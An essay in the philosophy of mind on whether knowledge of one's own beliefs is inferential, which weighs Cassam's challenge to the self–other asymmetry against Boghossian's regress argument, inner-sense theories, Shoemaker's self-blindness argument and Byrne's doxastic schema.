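# Whether we know our own beliefs by inference, and what follows for the asymmetry between self-knowledge and knowledge of other minds

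## What the asymmetry thesis says, and what "inferential" means

In philosophy, "self-knowledge" usually means knowledge of one's own mental states, such as feelings, desires and beliefs. Since Descartes, most philosophers have thought that it differs markedly from all other knowledge, including knowledge of other people's minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), they agree on little about where the difference lies. Some now argue that the difference is smaller than it looks, at least for belief, because people infer what they themselves believe much as they infer what others believe.

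Anna looks out of the window on a wet morning. If someone asked whether she believes that it is raining, she would say yes at once, without checking whether she had reached for an umbrella. Her husband Ben is in the hall, pulling on his boots and grumbling about the weather, and Anna can tell from this that he believes it is raining too. Without such evidence, she could only guess what he believes.

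Philosophers used to describe this contrast in stronger terms. Descartes held that nobody can be wrong about their current thoughts, and that having a thought is enough to be able to know that one has it. Aristotle, Augustine and Locke held similar views, according to the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), but most philosophers have since given them up. A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges both claims. Kate believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother, but in fact she trusts her mother. So Kate has a false belief about her own attitude and doesn't know her real one. A follower of Descartes can answer that Kate took somebody's word for it instead of looking for herself. But this answer weakens the claim that nobody can be wrong, since it limits infallibility, as Descartes did, to people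 who look with great care.

### The thesis and its two halves

Boghossian, in *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989), rejected the Cartesian claims about thoughts but insisted that a "profound asymmetry" remains between the way he knows his own thoughts and the way he may know someone else's. Cassam, in *What Asymmetry?* (2015), formulated this as the thesis that knowledge of one's own thoughts is normally direct, while knowledge of another person's thoughts is normally indirect. "Direct" here means non-inferential, or not resting on evidence. Cassam treats these two definitions as equivalent, as most defenders of the thesis do, but admits in a note that they may not be.

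The thesis has one half about oneself and one half about others, and either could be true without the other. Cassam argues against the half about oneself and defends the half about others. His simplest example for the latter is conversation. If you ask a friend where he thinks Napoleon was born and he answers "Corsica", you now know what he thinks. But you are justified in believing that he thinks so only if you are justified in believing that he said it because he thinks so, and not through a slip of the tongue or a wish to mislead you. You are inferring his belief as the best explanation of his words, though the inference can be too quick and routine to be called detective work.

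The word "normally" protects the thesis from single counterexamples. Kate's case doesn't refute it, because people don't normally learn their own attitudes from a therapist. Cassam distinguishes two things the word might mean. It could mean that self-knowledge is direct most of the time, or that indirect self-knowledge is somehow deviant, however often it happens. A critic of the thesis therefore needs examples of inferred self-knowledge that are both common and not deviant.

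Cassam thinks we have to settle the scope, type and status of the asymmetry thesis before we can decide whether it is true. Different answers give different theses, some much easier to defend than others.

### Which thoughts it covers

The word "thought" can refer to an event or a lasting state. An occurrent thought is an event that happens in a person's mind at a certain moment and then ends. Boghossian's example is the thought that even lousy composers sometimes write great arias, which a person knows she is thinking as she thinks it. A standing belief is one that a person holds whether or not it is on her mind. Anna believes that Napoleon was born in Corsica even while she is doing her taxes or sleeping. Beliefs, like desires, hopes and intentions, are propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition. Most of a person's attitudes at any time are standing ones.

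Standing beliefs are the harder case for anyone who thinks self-knowledge is direct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standing belief consists, partly or wholly, in dispositions to reason, act and feel in certain ways. To believe that there is lemonade in the refrigerator is, among other things, to be disposed to go there when one wants lemonade, and to be surprised if the shelf is empty. One can say "I believe there is lemonade in the refrigerator" when none of this is happening. It is therefore much less clear what one would notice in this case than in the case of the thought about composers, where at least something was happening that one could be aware of.

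Boghossian's claim covers what he believes, desires, hopes or expects, so it includes standing attitudes. But his example is an occurrent thought, and Cassam objects that it does nothing to support the wider claim. The objection seems right. Later in the same paper, Boghossian says that a full treatment would distinguish fleeting thoughts from fixed beliefs and consider what follows for how we know them. He sets the matter aside because his own puzzle does not depend on it. That was reasonable for his purposes, but it means that the passage most often quoted for the asymmetry offers little support for it in the case of standing beliefs.

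The scope of the thesis also depends on what counts as evidence. Cassam, like nearly everybody, is prepared to find it plausible that people do not normally learn of their own occurrent thoughts by watching their own behaviour. Richard Moran, another defender of the thesis, makes the stronger claim that a person knows her own thoughts without evidence of any kind. Sensations, mental images and words running through her head would all be non-behavioural evidence, and she could rely on them without ever consulting her behaviour. Showing that Anna did not look to see whether she was holding an umbrella does not rule this out.

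Anna's belief about the rain is also an easy case because her knowledge of it is what Cassam calls trivial self-knowledge. She is unlikely to be wrong about what she believes, knowing it takes almost no effort, and it has no bearing on the sort of person she takes herself to be. The rain may matter to her, but it hardly matters whether she knows that she believes it is raining. Cassam calls knowing whether one really wants another child substantial self-knowledge, though he thinks the difference is one of degree. Defenders of the thesis could restrict it to trivial cases, but Cassam points out that this would be a large concession, because they state the thesis without any such restriction.

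Pain and other sensations need separate treatment. Many philosophers hold that a sensation is always as it seems, so if it seems to Anna that she is in pain, then she is in pain. Boghossian allows that Descartes may have been right about sensations, since it seems part of what it is to be in pain that the pain registers as pain. Nothing like that holds for belief, because a man can have sexist beliefs without realising it and can sincerely deny them. So showing that we know our pains directly would not show that we know our beliefs directly.

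### Two senses of "inferential"

Cassam's question about type is whether the asymmetry concerns how people reach their beliefs about minds or what supports those beliefs. Knowledge is psychologically inferential if the person reached it by a mental transition, conscious or not, from other beliefs or evidence. It is epistemically inferential if her justification comes at least in part from her justification for believing something else, however she reached the belief. The second contrast has several names in work on justification. Malmgren (2018) lists "mediate" and "immediate", "non-basic" and "basic", and "derived" and "foundational", and takes the distinction between inferential and non-inferential knowledge to depend on a parallel distinction between kinds of justification.

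Cassam borrows from James Pryor the point that one belief can be necessary for forming another without helping to justify it. To believe that it is raining, Anna probably needs many other beliefs, such as that rain is water and that it falls from the sky, because without some of them she could hardly have the thought. But what she sees through the window supports her belief this morning, and her general beliefs about rain only put her in a position to have a belief on the subject. So a belief that depends on others in this way may not be epistemically inferential. To show that it is, one has to show that its support comes from the support for some other belief.

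Cassam's case of Marvin and Maria, an academic couple, shows how knowledge could be inferential in the epistemic sense without being inferential in the psychological sense. Over the years Marvin has learned to recognise the look of incredulity that Maria wears during a talk she strongly disagrees with. When he sees the look, he knows that she thinks the speaker is mistaken. Suppose that he makes no inference, not even a rapid one that escapes his notice. Cassam argues that Marvin's justification still depends on his justification for believing that she looks that way because she disagrees, and not because she has indigestion. If he is not justified in believing that, he is not justified in believing that she thinks the speaker is mistaken.

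That argument is persuasive but, because of Pryor's point, perhaps not decisive. Someone could reply that although news of Maria's indigestion would destroy Marvin's justification, this doesn't show that he had been relying on a belief about her digestion. Similarly, evidence that the lighting is misleading would undermine a belief about the colour of a wall, but not everyone thinks that a belief about the lighting was therefore among one's reasons. Cassam's reading is the better one here because Marvin could hardly connect the look on Maria's face with the lecture unless he knew something about her. He needs to have learned what the look means, since a stranger with equally good eyesight would see the same look without understanding it.

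Marvin would probably protest that he did not infer anything, he could just see it. Cassam answers that seeing something can involve inferring it. A cook who looks into the oven sees that the food is done, but only in the sense that she infers it from the bubbling on the surface. Cassam also uses an argument from Gilbert Harman. Suppose you correctly believe that there is a candle in front of you, but a mirror blocks your view and you see the reflection of another candle off to one side. Your belief is true and justified, but it is not knowledge. Harman's explanation is that you falsely inferred that things look as they do because of a candle ahead. This supports Cassam only if the false inference is the reason you lack knowledge. Alex Byrne, in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), prefers to explain such cases by the fact that the belief could easily have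 been false. If he is right, the candle case is not evidence of hidden inferences, so the oven is the safer example.

Knowledge that is inferential psychologically but not epistemically is harder to find, though this case may be an example. Ruth skims the leaflet for a tablet, carelessly misreads "relieves headaches" as "causes headaches", and takes the tablet. An hour later she concludes that she must have a headache by now, turns her attention to her head, and finds that she does. She inferred the belief from the leaflet, but because she misread it carelessly, it gives her no justification. So if she knows that she has a headache, it is because her head hurts.

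Somebody's knowledge of what they believe may be inferential even when they report that they simply know it, without working it out. They may have made an inference too fast to notice. Even if they made none, the justification for their belief about what they believe may still depend on something else they are justified in believing.

### A starting point or a conclusion

Defenders of the asymmetry thesis have tended to treat it as a datum that an account of self-knowledge has to respect or explain away. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that people learn about their own minds in broadly the way they learn about other people's, largely from what they do and say. Boghossian and Donald Davidson both quickly dismiss this view. Davidson argues that he normally knows what he believes before he speaks or acts. Cassam thinks neither sees much need to argue that the asymmetry exists.

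Whether the thesis is a datum or a conclusion affects who bears the burden of proof. If it is a datum, inferentialism (the view that knowledge of one's own attitudes is normally inferential) begins at a disadvantage, and its supporters have to explain why things are not as they appear. If it is a conclusion, its defenders have to argue for it. Cassam thinks they do, and his best reason comes from the two senses of "inferential". Attending to one's own experience could reveal at most that one made no *conscious* inference. The source of a justification cannot appear to a person in the way that a colour or an ache can. So it cannot be a datum that self-knowledge is epistemically direct.

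Boghossian's wording doesn't separate the two senses. He writes that the difference between knowing himself and knowing others lies in how the beliefs "are arrived at, or justified", not in their epistemic status. Cassam finds this hard to understand, since how a belief is justified is surely part of its epistemic status. But Boghossian had just rejected Descartes's claim that self-knowledge is infallible, so by "status" he may well have meant how secure the beliefs are. If so, he was making the sensible point that the asymmetry concerns directness and would remain even if people were often wrong about themselves.

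### Privileged access and peculiar access

The security of self-knowledge is easy to confuse with the method of acquiring it, partly because "privileged access" has been used for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the phrase for the two together, while Byrne, in his half of Byrne and Boyle, distinguishes them. On his definitions, a person has privileged access to her mental states if her beliefs about them are more likely to amount to knowledge than her corresponding beliefs about other people's. She has peculiar access if she has a way of knowing about them that she cannot use to know about anyone else's. Some writers set a stricter standard for privileged access. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, also compares beliefs about one's own mental states with beliefs about everyday objects, but the asymmetry thesis concerns the comparison with beliefs about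 other minds.

An itch illustrates peculiar access. In *Introspection and Evidence*, Byrne says that however I find out that I have an itch, I can't find out about yours in the same way. I have to watch you scratch, notice the insect bite, or be told.

Byrne holds that neither privileged nor peculiar access entails the other. Suppose Anna had a gauge in her head that was wired only to her own beliefs and was right about half the time, and she had nothing else to go on. Her access to her beliefs would be peculiar, since she could not use the gauge on Ben, but it would not be privileged, because she could learn Ben's beliefs more reliably from evidence such as his boots. Ryle's view illustrates the opposite case. He thought that any advantage people have in knowing themselves is a matter of degree and comes from always being there to observe their own behaviour. On this view, Ben has privileged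 access to himself without peculiar access, because he learns about himself in the same way Anna does but is there to observe his behaviour when she is away.

Winokur (2022) describes self-knowledge as more secure than knowledge of others and as acquired by a special method, and says that both differences hold systematically but not universally. Kate is an exception to both, since she used a method open to anyone and reached the wrong conclusion.

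The "cannot" in peculiar access can be read more or less strictly. Some philosophers believe in an inner sense, a mechanism that detects one's own mental states somewhat as the eyes detect objects. One of them, David Armstrong, allowed that such a mechanism could in principle connect to another person's mind, which would amount to a kind of telepathy. On his view, people's access to themselves is peculiar only because of how the mechanism happens to connect. If "cannot" means "could not under any circumstances", inner sense does not give people peculiar access.

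Peculiar access need not be direct either. Byrne thinks that people know their beliefs by inferring "I believe that p" from "p", a pattern called the doxastic schema, which works only in one's own case. If he is right, self-knowledge is inferential even though it has its own method.

A direct justification can also be weak, because "direct" means only that the justification has no intermediate steps. The feeling of having met a stranger before usually involves no identifiable inference, and it is often mistaken. Inferred conclusions, meanwhile, can be very secure. Suppose a woman has refused to fly for thirty years, reads every crash report, and begs her children to take the train, but has never asked herself whether she believes flying is dangerous. One evening she goes over this record and concludes that she does. She inferred this from her own behaviour, and few conclusions about anyone's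 mind are safer.

Evidence about error therefore bears on the two properties differently. If people are wrong about their own attitudes fairly often, their access to them is less secure than they suppose. To show that their access is also indirect, we need a further argument that the mistakes are of a kind that inference would produce and a faulty direct method would not.

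## Why knowledge of one's own beliefs has seemed direct

### The appeal to appearances

Many philosophers think self-knowledge is direct because that is how it seems. In *First Person Authority* and a companion essay, *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Davidson treats this as a fact that philosophers have to explain. He repeats a story about a little girl who, told to be sure of her meaning before she spoke, asked how she could know what she thought until she saw what she said. Davidson admits that he sometimes learns what he believes this way, and that at times he may have no other way. But he seldom needs to, and even when he has evidence about his own beliefs, he rarely uses it.

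Hardly anyone would dispute what Davidson reports about himself. But to conclude from it that his knowledge of his own beliefs is direct, we must also assume that he would notice if he were relying on evidence.

Boghossian's example of the lousy composers, in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, supports the stronger argument that the evidence isn't available. You could not have learned from what you did that you were thinking about composers, because the thought had not had time to affect your behaviour. He thinks that whatever evidence an inferential account requires, we could describe someone who knows her thoughts without it.

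As Cassam points out, the example at most rules out behavioural evidence for an occurrent thought, so people might still infer their standing beliefs from other kinds of evidence. Boghossian's wider claim is also weaker than it looks. Even if, for each kind of evidence, there is a case in which someone knows what she believes without it, there may be no case in which she knows it without any evidence. Anna might know that she believes it is raining from the words running through her head on Monday, and from a sinking feeling about the washing on Tuesday.

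Cassam also rejects the premise that people notice the evidence they rely on, because inferences can be unconscious. In *Self-Knowledge and Inference*, a chapter of his book *Self-Knowledge for Humans*, he suggests that "just knowing" what one wants and having to work it out differ only in how obvious the inference is. This defends inferentialism against the objection that self-knowledge seems direct, but it gives little reason to believe inferentialism. If an inference can be too quick to notice, failing to notice one is not evidence either way, and anyone who claims that Anna made one has to show that it explains something. In any case, Anna cannot tell where her justification comes from by how direct her knowledge seems.

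Boghossian also appeals to how people treat each other's claims about their own minds. He does not defend his claims about his own mind, and he thinks it would normally make no sense to ask him to. According to *Introduction to Knowing Our Own Minds* (2000), a person's opinion about what she thinks or hopes usually carries authority just because she holds it, whereas she has to find out her height or date of birth by the same kind of investigation anyone else would use.

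This deference could have other explanations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers attribute it to a social convention. On this view, someone who answers "I believe it's raining" with "no, you don't" has misunderstood how people talk about minds. Cassam adds that "I believe that" is often just a way of putting forward what follows. If Anna says "I believe the shop is shut", the natural way to contradict her is to say that the shop is open. She wasn't really talking about her mind, so we wouldn't expect anyone to ask how she knows what she believes.

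Davidson finds it strange that people trust claims made without evidence more than claims made with it, and he offers an explanation based on language. Suppose he says "Wagner died happy", and he and his hearer both know that he holds this sentence true. They also both know that he knows what he means by it. It follows that he knows what he believes. His hearer may not, because she still has to work out what he meant from evidence such as his other words, his actions and his education. Davidson could occasionally be wrong about what his words mean. But he can't sensibly wonder whether he generally means what he says, because his words must generally mean what he intends if anyone can interpret them at all.

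If this is right, a speaker can know *what* he believes without the inference his hearer needs. But Davidson assumes that the speaker knows he holds the sentence true. Knowing that one holds "Wagner died happy" true is very close to knowing that one believes Wagner died happy, so an inferentialist could accept the whole explanation and still ask how the speaker knows he holds the sentence true.

### Boghossian's regress argument

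Boghossian has another argument, which does not depend on appearances. It starts from internalism about justification, the view that a person is justified in believing something only if the belief is reasonable from her own point of view. He illustrates this with Sam, who believes he is clairvoyant, for no good reason and despite scientific evidence against it. Sam comes to believe that the President is in New York, although news reports and apparently live television pictures place him in Washington. In fact the reports are an official hoax, the President is in New York, and Sam's clairvoyance is completely reliable. Internalists still deny that Sam is justified, because all the evidence he has suggests he is wrong.

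Internalists therefore think that people who infer one thing from another must know what they are inferring it from. Suppose Anna infers that she believes it is raining from her belief that she has picked up her umbrella. Applied to her, Boghossian's conditions for a justified conclusion are roughly these:

1. She believes that she has picked up her umbrella.
2. The fact that she has picked it up would justify the conclusion that she believes it is raining.
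3. She knows that she believes she has picked it up.
4. She knows that this belief justifies her conclusion.
5. She draws the conclusion because she knows what she believes about the umbrella and knows that it justifies the conclusion.

Under the third condition, Anna can know that she has one belief only if she already knows that she has another. If people know their beliefs only by inference, she must have inferred that she has the other belief from a further belief that she knew she had, and so on without end. Boghossian concludes that not all knowledge of one's beliefs can be inferential.

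This is different from the familiar problem that every justified belief seems to need another justified belief behind it. Boghossian sets that problem aside by not requiring Anna's belief about the umbrella to be justified. He also thinks it wouldn't help to adopt coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by belonging to a suitable system of beliefs. On an internalist version of that view, Anna would have to know what else she believes to see that the new belief belongs.

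The argument needs internalism, which Boghossian describes but does not defend. Externalists think a reliably formed belief can be justified even if the person can't see why, so they don't have to accept that Anna must know what she is inferring from. The University of Notre Dame's course notes *Boghossian's argument that self-knowledge can be justified by neither inference nor introspection* (2004) therefore present the argument as an objection to the combination of inferentialism and internalism. The notes add that some self-knowledge could be inferential even if the argument succeeds.

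The same notes give a weaker version of the internalist requirement, on which Anna must believe, but need not know, that she believes she has picked up her umbrella. She could meet this requirement with an unjustified belief about herself, and the regress could stop there, since Boghossian has agreed not to demand justification at every step. An internalist would probably answer that someone who merely assumes she has evidence is little better off than Sam.

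Cassam thinks an inferentialist can answer the argument without giving up internalism. Boghossian assumes that people could infer their beliefs only from other beliefs, but feelings, mental images and inner speech are not beliefs. You might say that the government will win the next election and notice that the words don't feel true. If you conclude that you don't believe it, you have inferred this from a feeling. Internalists should not object, since a feeling is as internal to your mental life as anything could be.

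Cassam replies that you could know about the feeling directly, because the inferentialism he defends concerns only standing attitudes. On this hybrid view, people know their passing thoughts and feelings without inference, and infer their standing beliefs from them. This accepts Boghossian's point that people must know *some* mental states directly. But his argument doesn't show that these must include standing beliefs, so Cassam's reply seems good enough.

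Cassam is not content with the hybrid view. In *Knowing Your Evidence*, the next chapter of his book, he argues that people often have to interpret their feelings and inner speech too. A woman folding her son's outgrown clothes says to herself "I want another one". She knows that she means another child only because she knows what has been on her mind. Cassam therefore accepts a circle in which people use their feelings to interpret their attitudes, and use their attitudes and recent thoughts to interpret their feelings. He considers the circle harmless as long as nobody has to know something already in order to come to know it. But this coherentist answer is open to Boghossian's objection to internalist coherentism, so the hybrid view is the safer reply.

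Christopher Peacocke has suggested how people could know even their standing beliefs directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that consciously judging that it is snowing gives you a reason to think you believe it, even if you don't notice yourself judging. In the same way, an itch gives you a reason to scratch even if you don't reflect on it. Cassam thinks that someone who infers a conclusion from evidence has to know the evidence. If you conclude from droppings and half-eaten food that there is a pig nearby, you must know about the droppings and the food. Peacocke can agree, because he doesn't think that people infer what they believe from their judgements.

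Annalisa Coliva objects that a conscious thought such as "things will look up" doesn't reveal whether it is a judgement or a wish. Conor McHugh answers that judging has a feel of its own, at least in ordinary cases of self-knowledge. If Coliva is right, a person would need something besides the thought itself to know that she believes it.

### The monitoring mechanism

According to Boghossian, if people know some of their thoughts without inference, they either observe them inwardly or know them on the basis of nothing, or at least nothing empirical. Theories of inner sense develop the first option, though their supporters don't think there is an organ for inner observation or that a belief looks like anything.

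Nichols and Stich, in *Reading One's Own Mind*, call their version the Monitoring Mechanism Theory. *Knowing Your Own Beliefs* (2020) explains that they assume that to believe something is to have a representation of it in one's "belief box". Being in the box just means playing the role that beliefs play in someone's thinking and behaviour.

Nichols and Stich describe what the mechanism does in a passage from their book *Mindreading* (2003), reprinted by MIT OpenCourseWare (2015). Suppose someone asks Anna whether she believes that Napoleon was born in Corsica. Her belief box already contains the representation "Napoleon was born in Corsica". The question activates the mechanism, which copies the representation, embeds the copy in the frame "I believe that ___", and puts the result in the box. Since Anna believes whatever is in the box, she now believes that she believes Napoleon was born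 in Corsica. Nichols and Stich think such a mechanism would be "trivial to implement", and they suggest that it, or a parallel one, also produces people's beliefs about their desires, intentions and imaginings.

This process takes Anna from one belief to another, but it isn't an inference, because she doesn't treat Napoleon's birthplace as a reason for thinking anything about herself. The mechanism detects her belief about Napoleon in much the same way as it would detect a desire.

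The process would explain why she answers readily, but it doesn't yet give her a justification that would satisfy an internalist. Supporters of inner sense usually say that the self-ascription is knowledge because the mechanism is reliable, but Sam's clairvoyance was reliable too. So anyone who rejects inferentialism because of Boghossian's regress cannot easily turn to inner sense, since the regress argument depends on internalism and inner sense fits much better with externalism.

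Boghossian has a different objection to inner observation. Many philosophers hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. On this view, Anna's thoughts are about water partly because the liquid in the lakes and rivers around her is H2O, and she could not discover that by looking inward. A copying mechanism seems to avoid this difficulty, because if the original representation is about water, so is the copy, whether or not Anna knows what makes it so.

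If Nichols and Stich are right, people should be able to report their standing beliefs quickly and on any subject, without evidence about themselves. They should be able to do this even if they are bad at mindreading, the ordinary capacity to attribute mental states on the basis of behaviour, speech and circumstances. The monitoring mechanism is separate from that capacity, so some people might lose one and keep the other. And because the mechanism only copies beliefs a person already has, it should not by itself lead anyone to claim a plausible belief that she doesn't have.

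Unacknowledged prejudice is a harder case for the theory. An employer sincerely says that women are as good at engineering as men, but he keeps marking down women's applications, and the best explanation is that he thinks women are worse at it. If he does believe this, the belief is in the box and the mechanism ought to detect it. A defender can reply that the mechanism works only when something activates it in the right way, or that the employer's prejudice is a habit of association rather than a belief, in which case he has reported his beliefs correctly. But nothing in the copying process would make it skip embarrassing beliefs, so if people miss those more often than others, something outside the mechanism must be interfering.

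Self-deception can also produce the opposite mistake. A mother tells herself that she believes her son is innocent when she doesn't. The mechanism cannot have copied this belief, because she didn't have it. Peter Carruthers, a critic of inner sense, says in his essay for the National Humanities Center that evidence of people misreporting their thoughts has forced Nichols and Stich to accept two methods. On this view, people sometimes detect their attitudes directly and sometimes interpret themselves as they would interpret anyone else. This explains the mother's mistake, but if there are two methods, someone's readiness to report a belief no longer shows that she detected it.

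### Whether a rational person could be self-blind

If we detect our beliefs through a mechanism, an "inner sense", that mechanism could presumably fail without any loss of intelligence, as sight can. Someone could then be rational and intelligent, and have the concept of belief, but lack the special access to her own beliefs that other people have to theirs. Sydney Shoemaker called such a person "self-blind" and argued that no such person is possible. Since the inner sense view seems to imply that one is possible, he concluded that the view is false.

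His main argument, which an MIT OpenCourseWare handout discusses, concerns an imaginary man called George, who is supposed to be rational but self-blind. It relies on G. E. Moore's paradox. "It's snowing but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since people are often ignorant of the weather, but nobody can sensibly assert it. Because George is rational, he can see that such remarks are absurd. So whenever he is prepared to say that it is snowing, he will also be prepared to say that he believes it is. He can also see that telling people what he believes helps them to cooperate with him. He therefore ends up talking and acting just like someone with ordinary self-knowledge, and there seems to be no good reason to call him self-blind.

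Shoemaker would deny that George was rational if he did not behave like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shoemaker thinks a self-blind person would have to regard himself as a stranger. He might watch himself taking aspirin without grasping that he was in pain.

Charles Siewert, whose objection Winokur discusses, doubts that cooperation requires self-knowledge. He asks whether creatures could reveal their attitudes in everything they do, and so get help when they need it, without any idea that they have attitudes. It is also unclear how far the argument extends beyond belief. One of the MIT OpenCourseWare handouts gives examples such as "Please close the window, but I don't want you to". Most of us would find this odd, but we can imagine someone saying it while reluctantly following doctor's orders.

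A more damaging objection is that Shoemaker could be right about George and wrong about inner sense. Amy Kind argues in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003) that he conflates self-knowledge with introspective awareness. Even if every rational person can know her own beliefs, she might know them through an inner sense. Cassam makes a similar point in favour of inference. Even if you could not have a desire without knowing about it, you might still know about it by inference. So a proof that self-blindness is impossible would not show that self-knowledge is direct.

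Shoemaker's own explanation does make this knowledge direct. He thinks that for a rational person with the concept of belief, believing that it is snowing consists partly in believing that one believes it. She does not move from the first belief to the second, so she does not infer it. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, calls theories of this kind constitutive, because on them either the mental state or the belief that one is in it depends on the other for its existence. But Parrott argues that the state and the belief can be entirely distinct even if self-blindness is impossible.

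The prejudiced employer is a problem for Shoemaker because the employer seems to have a belief without knowing that he has it. Shoemaker could reply that his claim covers only fully rational people, and that the employer may not be one, since his opinions conflict with his conduct. But if nobody with a hidden prejudice counts as fully rational, the claim leaves out a great many people and explains little about how human beings know their beliefs. Cassam and Hilary Kornblith both make this objection.

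Declan Smithies avoids it by changing what counts as a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that to believe something is to be disposed to judge it true when one consciously considers the question. The employer considers whether women are worse engineers and judges that they aren't, so on this definition he has no such belief to be ignorant of. Akeel Bilgrami's account seems to give a similar result. He treats beliefs as commitments that a person must be prepared to criticise herself for failing to live up to. The employer would presumably be ashamed of his marking, so he is committed to the view that women and men are equally good. These definitions preserve the claim that people know their beliefs, but they leave out the state that best explains how he marks the applications. Even if we don't call that state a belief, we can still ask how he could find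 out about it.

Boghossian would say that mistakes of this sort count against constitutive theories in general. People can decide how much attention to pay to their thoughts, some adults report on their inner states better than others, and everyone is sometimes wrong about their own. He thinks the best explanation is that self-knowledge takes some work, and that people who are wrong about themselves could not get the relevant evidence. Constitutive theorists have to say instead that the person was in some way irrational. That is plausible for self-deception, but less so for Kate, whose main mistake was to trust her therapist.

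### Whether taking oneself to believe something can make it so

Coliva thinks that taking oneself to believe something can constitute believing it. Tyler Burge has described a judgement about oneself that does make itself true. If you judge "I am thinking that writing requires concentration", you are thereby thinking it, so the judgement can't be false. Boghossian points out that this doesn't extend to belief, since you can judge "I *believe* that writing requires concentration" without believing it. It doesn't even extend to the thought you had a moment ago, since you might misremember it.

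So Coliva needs more than Burge's kind of self-verification. Victoria McGeer's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as related to Coliva's, suggests what that might be. McGeer thinks that people who ascribe an attitude to themselves commit to behaving in ways that fit it. They are good at predicting their own behaviour because they can make their predictions come true. Suppose a reporter asks a councillor about a new bypass, and the councillor, who has never decided what he thinks about it, says he believes the town needs it. From then on he argues for it, votes for it, and feels caught out if somebody shows that his figures are wrong. He had no earlier belief to report, and it seems reasonable to say that he acquired one by answering.

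Kate thought she distrusted her mother but went on trusting her, so thinking that one has an attitude is not always enough to make it so. A defender of Coliva's view can answer that Kate accepted a diagnosis without committing herself to anything. This seems right, but it means that only some self-ascriptions can create the attitudes they describe, and we need a way to tell which ones.

The mother who tells herself that she believes her son is innocent is a harder case, because she may well have committed herself to his innocence. She tells the neighbours he is innocent and would be ashamed to say anything else, but she avoids the trial and has stopped asking him where he was that night. A defender of direct self-knowledge could say that she does believe he is innocent, because she is committed to it, but is also disposed to think and act as if he were guilty. In that case she is not wrong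 about what she believes, but she has missed the disposition that keeps her away from the courtroom, and she will not discover it by knowing about her commitment.

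## Inferring one's belief from facts about the world

If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you will probably think about armies, treaties and heads of state, not about yourself. Gareth Evans observed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that he would answer this question by attending to the same things he would consider if asked whether there will be a third world war. Philosophers call this the transparency method, in which you answer "Do I believe that p?" by answering "Is it the case that p?". The method doesn't require an inner sense or a record of your own behaviour.

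Evans did not explain how an answer to the second question gives you an answer to the first. Suppose Anna thinks about the world's armies and concludes that there will be a third world war. So far she has an opinion about the future, but she hasn't yet thought anything about herself. Byrne, in his half of Byrne and Boyle, thinks that the next step is an inference. He takes the pattern, and its name, from André Gallois, who called it the doxastic schema ("doxastic" means to do with belief):

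> p
>
> I believe that p

Anna reasons from the premise that there will be a third world war to the conclusion that she believes there will be one. This is her only premise, and it doesn't mention her.

Inferring that one believes something from the fact that it is true looks like terrible reasoning. The inference is not deductively valid, because a war could break out that Anna never expected. It isn't inductively strong either, because the premise doesn't make the conclusion likely. Barz (2019), in *The puzzle of transparency and how to solve it*, uses the example that Toronto is in Ontario, which is true but gives nobody a reason to expect that Wolfgang Barz of Frankfurt has a belief about it.

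Gallois saw the problem and defended the schema indirectly, by arguing that someone who never used it would have a deeply irrational picture of the world. He imagines a creationist who comes to accept the theory of evolution. Gallois thinks that if the man never ascribed the first belief to himself, he can't remember it as a belief, only as the fact that yesterday life was six thousand years old. This contradicts what he believes today. Byrne replies that the man won't remember it at all. When an animal with no concept of belief learns that it was wrong, one belief simply replaces another, and there is nothing wrong with the animal's memory. And even if Gallois were right, he would have shown only that rational people must use the schema, not that it gives them knowledge.

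### Why Byrne thinks it yields knowledge

Byrne's own defence starts from the principle that you can't infer anything from a premise unless you believe it. If Anna infers from the premise that there will be a third world war that she believes there will be one, then her conclusion is true, unless she somehow loses the belief in the instant it takes her to draw it. Byrne calls the schema "strongly self-verifying". Unlike Burge's judgement about writing, Anna's conclusion doesn't make itself true. Its truth is guaranteed because she draws it from this premise, and she could have been wrong if she had reached it another way, such as by trusting a therapist.

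Her conclusion is also *safe*, meaning it could not easily have been false. Many philosophers think knowledge has to be safe, which would explain why a lucky guess is not knowledge.

The schema works even if the premise is false. In an example of Gallois's, a man believes that he will meet a beautiful stranger because his fortune-teller says so. Even if his belief is unjustified and false, he can still know that he has it. This seems to be a problem for Byrne if, as Harman held about the candle and the mirror, a conclusion inferred from a falsehood is not knowledge. But Byrne attributes such failures to a lack of safety, and the man's belief about himself is safe, because if he hadn't believed the prediction, he would have had no premise to reason from.

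On this account, the client's knowledge is psychologically inferential because he moves from one belief to another. But he has no justification for believing that he will meet a stranger, so the justification for his belief about himself can't come from that belief. His knowledge therefore seems not to be inferential in the epistemic sense.

Byrne compares the schema with "p, so I know that p". This seems just as natural, because people also answer "Do you know whether the shop is open?" by thinking about the shop. But if the client used it, he would wrongly conclude that he knows he will meet a stranger. Believing the premise is enough to make "I believe that p" true, whereas "I know that p" is true only if he knows the premise.

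Byrne claims that people already form most of their beliefs about their own beliefs by following the doxastic schema, so we should assume that it gives them knowledge unless there is a compelling reason to think otherwise. He doesn't claim to have proved that it does, since a belief can be safe without being knowledge. His argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that people really do reason like this, and Evans's example supports that claim less than it seems to. Barnett, in *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief*, imagines a stranger asking "Do you know how to get to Washington Square Park?". You think about the streets because the stranger wants directions. If she were merely curious about your knowledge of the city, you could say yes without working out the route. Similarly, a friend who asks Evans's question, whether you think there will be a war, probably wants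 to talk about the war.

If people use the schema, Byrne can explain both privileged and peculiar access. Anna's access to her beliefs is privileged because the schema always gives her a true conclusion, while the evidence about Ben's beliefs can mislead her. Her access is peculiar because the schema works only for her own beliefs. She could reason "There will be a third world war, so Ben believes that there will be", but she would often be wrong, because she can use this premise even if Ben doesn't believe it.

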